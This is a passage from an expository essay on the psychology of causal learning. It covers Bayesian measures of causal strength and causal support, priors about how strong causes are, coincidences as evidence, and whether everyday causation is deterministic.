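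### Whether a cause exists and how strong it is

Research on adults relies more on mathematical models of causal learning. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) separates the question of whether a suspected cause has any effect at all (causal structure) from how often it produces that effect (causal strength), which earlier models had conflated.

The paper opens with an unbroken run of successes from 18th-century medicine. The physician James Currie described a contagious fever that affected 16 people and killed two. He treated seven patients with cold water, and all seven recovered. This encouraged him to use the treatment on hundreds of others.

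One measure of strength is causal power, the probability that a cause would produce the effect in a case where nothing else does. With r₁ for the rate of the effect when the cause is present and r₀ for the rate when it is absent, causal power is

(r₁ − r₀)/(1 − r₀)

All seven treated patients recovered, compared with seven of the nine untreated patients, so the causal power of cold water is (1 − 7/9)/(1 − 7/9), or 1. An unbroken run of successes of any length gives a causal power of 1, unless the effect is certain even without the cause.

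For structure, Griffiths and Tenenbaum propose a measure called causal support, which is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. It compares the hypothesis that the cause has some effect with the hypothesis that it has none, using uniform priors for the unknown strengths. For Currie's patients the calculation is as follows:

1. If the water did nothing, all 16 patients had the same unknown recovery rate. The average likelihood of 14 recoveries and two deaths is 14! × 2!/17!, or 0.00049.
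2. If the water had some effect, the treated patients had a second chance to recover. Averaging over both unknown strengths gives 1/8 × (1/72 − 1/272), or 0.00128.
3. The Bayes factor is 0.00128/0.00049, or about 2.6.

The treatment gets the highest possible estimate of strength, but there is little evidence that it did anything, because the untreated patients usually recovered too.

### Two accounts of the prior

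The uniform priors in this calculation treat weak and strong causes as equally credible. Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, argue that people prefer explanations with few causes, each of them strong. They call this prior "sparse and strong". If w₀ is the strength of the background causes and w₁ the strength of the suspected cause, the prior is proportional to

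exp[−α(w₀ + 1 − w₁)] + exp[−α(1 − w₀ + w₁)]

The number α sets how strong the preference is, and Lu and colleagues use 5. The prior is highest when one cause always produces the effect and the other never does, so the expected strength of a suspected cause depends on the chance rate, which is how often the effect occurs without that cause. The expected strength is 0.80 at a chance rate of 10%, 0.50 at 50%, and 0.20 at 90%.

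The formula applies to causes that produce an effect. A cause that prevents an effect does not compete with the background causes in this way, so Lu and colleagues predicted that people would sometimes judge it stronger than a matched cause that produces an effect. In an experiment on proteins that turn genes on or off, 74 students rated the preventive causes higher on average. Lu and colleagues also found that sample size affects people's judgments of whether a cause exists, but less than causal support implies. This agrees with what Griffin and Tversky found for coins.

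Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, tried to measure the prior without assuming a formula. Their method, iterated learning, feeds people's answers back to them:

1. A participant sees how many of 16 DNA fragments express a gene without a certain protein, and how many of 16 do so with it.
2. She estimates the strength of the background causes and of the protein.
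3. A computer treats her estimates as the true strengths and generates new results from them, which she sees in a later trial about a different gene and protein.
4. As this repeats, the influence of the starting values fades, and her answers should increasingly reflect what she expected before seeing any data.

Yeung and Griffiths ran this experiment with 432 people. Half judged causes that produce an effect, and half judged causes that prevent one. After 12 rounds, the average estimate of the protein's strength was about 0.80, whether the true strength started at 0.3 or 0.7.

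The two accounts differ on what people expect when the effect is already common. The sparse and strong prior implies that the suspected cause is then probably weak. Yeung and Griffiths found that people expected the suspected cause to be strong whether or not the background causes were strong. They then asked another 432 people to judge strengths from 810 combinations of results. On a scale of 0 to 100, predictions of these judgments were typically off by 13.5 points with the measured prior, 16.7 with the uniform prior and 21.6 with the sparse and strong prior. The sparse and strong prior did best with α at 0.5, which makes it almost uniform.

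The measured prior also had peaks where both strengths were 0 or 1, which would make the effect fully predictable. The method could have produced some of these peaks, as critics of the deterministic view have suggested. If a participant answers 100%, the next results show the gene in all 16 exposed fragments, and someone who reports what she sees will answer 100% again. But this would not explain why strengths that started at 0.3 rose to about 0.8.

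Expectations also depended on the kind of cause. In a third experiment, 360 people judged machines that detect a special pencil lead, medicines that upset hormones, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who try to make molecules emit light. Their answers were closest to full predictability for the machines, followed by the medicines, the music and the psychics, but the differences between adjacent ranks were not statistically significant.

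### Five successes with a prior near certainty

Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that the guesser has a method and a 90% chance that the guesses are blind. If a method exists, its success rate p is unknown. The table compares a uniform prior on p with a Beta(9, 1) prior, whose density, 9p⁸, is concentrated near p = 1.

| | Uniform prior | Beta(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate before the game | 0.50 | 0.90 |
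| Average likelihood of five successes | 0.167 | 0.643 |
| Bayes factor for a method over blind guessing | 5.3 | 20.6 |
| Probability of a method after five successes | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a sixth success, if there is a method | 0.857 | 0.933 |

An onlooker who expects methods to be reliable now thinks the guesser probably has one, while an onlooker with a uniform prior still thinks luck is more likely. But the first onlooker's estimate of the method's success rate rises only from 0.90 to 0.93, so nearly all her confidence in its reliability comes from what she believed before the game.

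Her expectation also makes a miss stronger evidence against a method. If the guesser gets the sixth round wrong, the Bayes factor for a method falls from 20.6 to 2.7 with the Beta(9, 1) prior, but only from 5.3 to 1.5 with the uniform prior.

### When a coincidence becomes evidence

Griffiths and Tenenbaum apply the same reasoning to coincidences in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (2007). They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory a person currently favors. The support may not be strong enough to make her accept the alternative, because the alternative has a low prior probability. Nobody calls an irregular sequence of right and wrong guesses a coincidence, however improbable it is, because it doesn't support any alternative that anyone had in mind.

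By this definition, five correct calls from Savage's drunken friend are a coincidence, but the same run from the lady is good evidence that she can taste the difference, because her skill was more credible beforehand.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum found in a series of experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately. If that is right, people who mistakenly see a hidden cause behind a lucky streak usually do so because they thought the cause too likely beforehand. That may not fully explain the mistake, since Griffin and Tversky's students misjudged the evidence itself, especially when the samples were large.

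### What "causes" means in everyday speech

People can prefer strong causes and still allow exceptions. In *Is everyday causation deterministic or probabilistic?*, Frosch and Johnson-Laird (2011) argue for a stricter view, that "A causes B" ordinarily means B occurs whenever A does. In four experiments, most participants judged that a single case of A without B refuted such a claim. Participants were more likely to ask for several counterexamples to refute "A enables B".

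*Reasoning about cause and effect*, a summary by supporters of this view, adds that people can infer a cause from a single observation. But this inference does not require the cause to be deterministic. When a technique dislodged the bead from a child's nose, that single success was good evidence that the technique worked, although it failed with some other children.

Critics have called Frosch and Johnson-Laird's argument circular and objected that their materials suggested a deterministic reading. They also deny that rejecting a claim after one counterexample reliably shows that a person thinks causes are deterministic. In the critics' own experiments, people sometimes took "cause" to mean a guarantee and sometimes did not.

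Everyday examples support the critics. People say that smoking causes cancer although they know of smokers who never had it. Lu and colleagues point out that smoking could cause much of the cancer in a population even if few smokers get cancer from it, as long as enough people smoke. A determinist can reply that the sentence is shorthand, and that smoking always leads to cancer when certain other conditions are met. This reply protects the theory, but it also means that one smoker without cancer no longer refutes the claim, whereas Frosch and Johnson-Laird's evidence was that people treat a single counterexample as a refutation.

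The preschoolers saw the switch fail six times but, on Schulz and colleagues' reading, still believed that it caused the light and blamed the failures on something hidden. Frosch and Johnson-Laird's participants gave up the causal claim after one failure. Belief in determinism is compatible with both responses, so it cannot by itself predict what a person will do when the guesser misses.

### A useful assumption after a failure

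Schulz and colleagues suggest that assuming the world is deterministic is useful even if the assumption is false, because it makes people look for factors they have overlooked. For example, anyone who treated the O-ring damage on the space shuttle as random had no reason to look at the temperature. Lu and colleagues defend their prior on similarly practical grounds. They argue that people can keep track of only a limited number of causes, and that knowing about a strong cause helps them predict what will happen more than knowing about a weak one.

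Looking for a hidden cause can also turn up a false one. An onlooker who checks many irrelevant circumstances may find one that matches a blind guesser's misses by chance, and an onlooker who was sure the misses had a cause would be tempted to stop there. Testing the circumstance in new rounds would usually expose the mistake.

After five straight successes, an onlooker has no failure to explain, so assuming that causes are deterministic gives her no reason to look further. The assumption may even discourage her from looking, because "it always works" already seems a complete explanation. She could then overlook the kettle until someone moved it.
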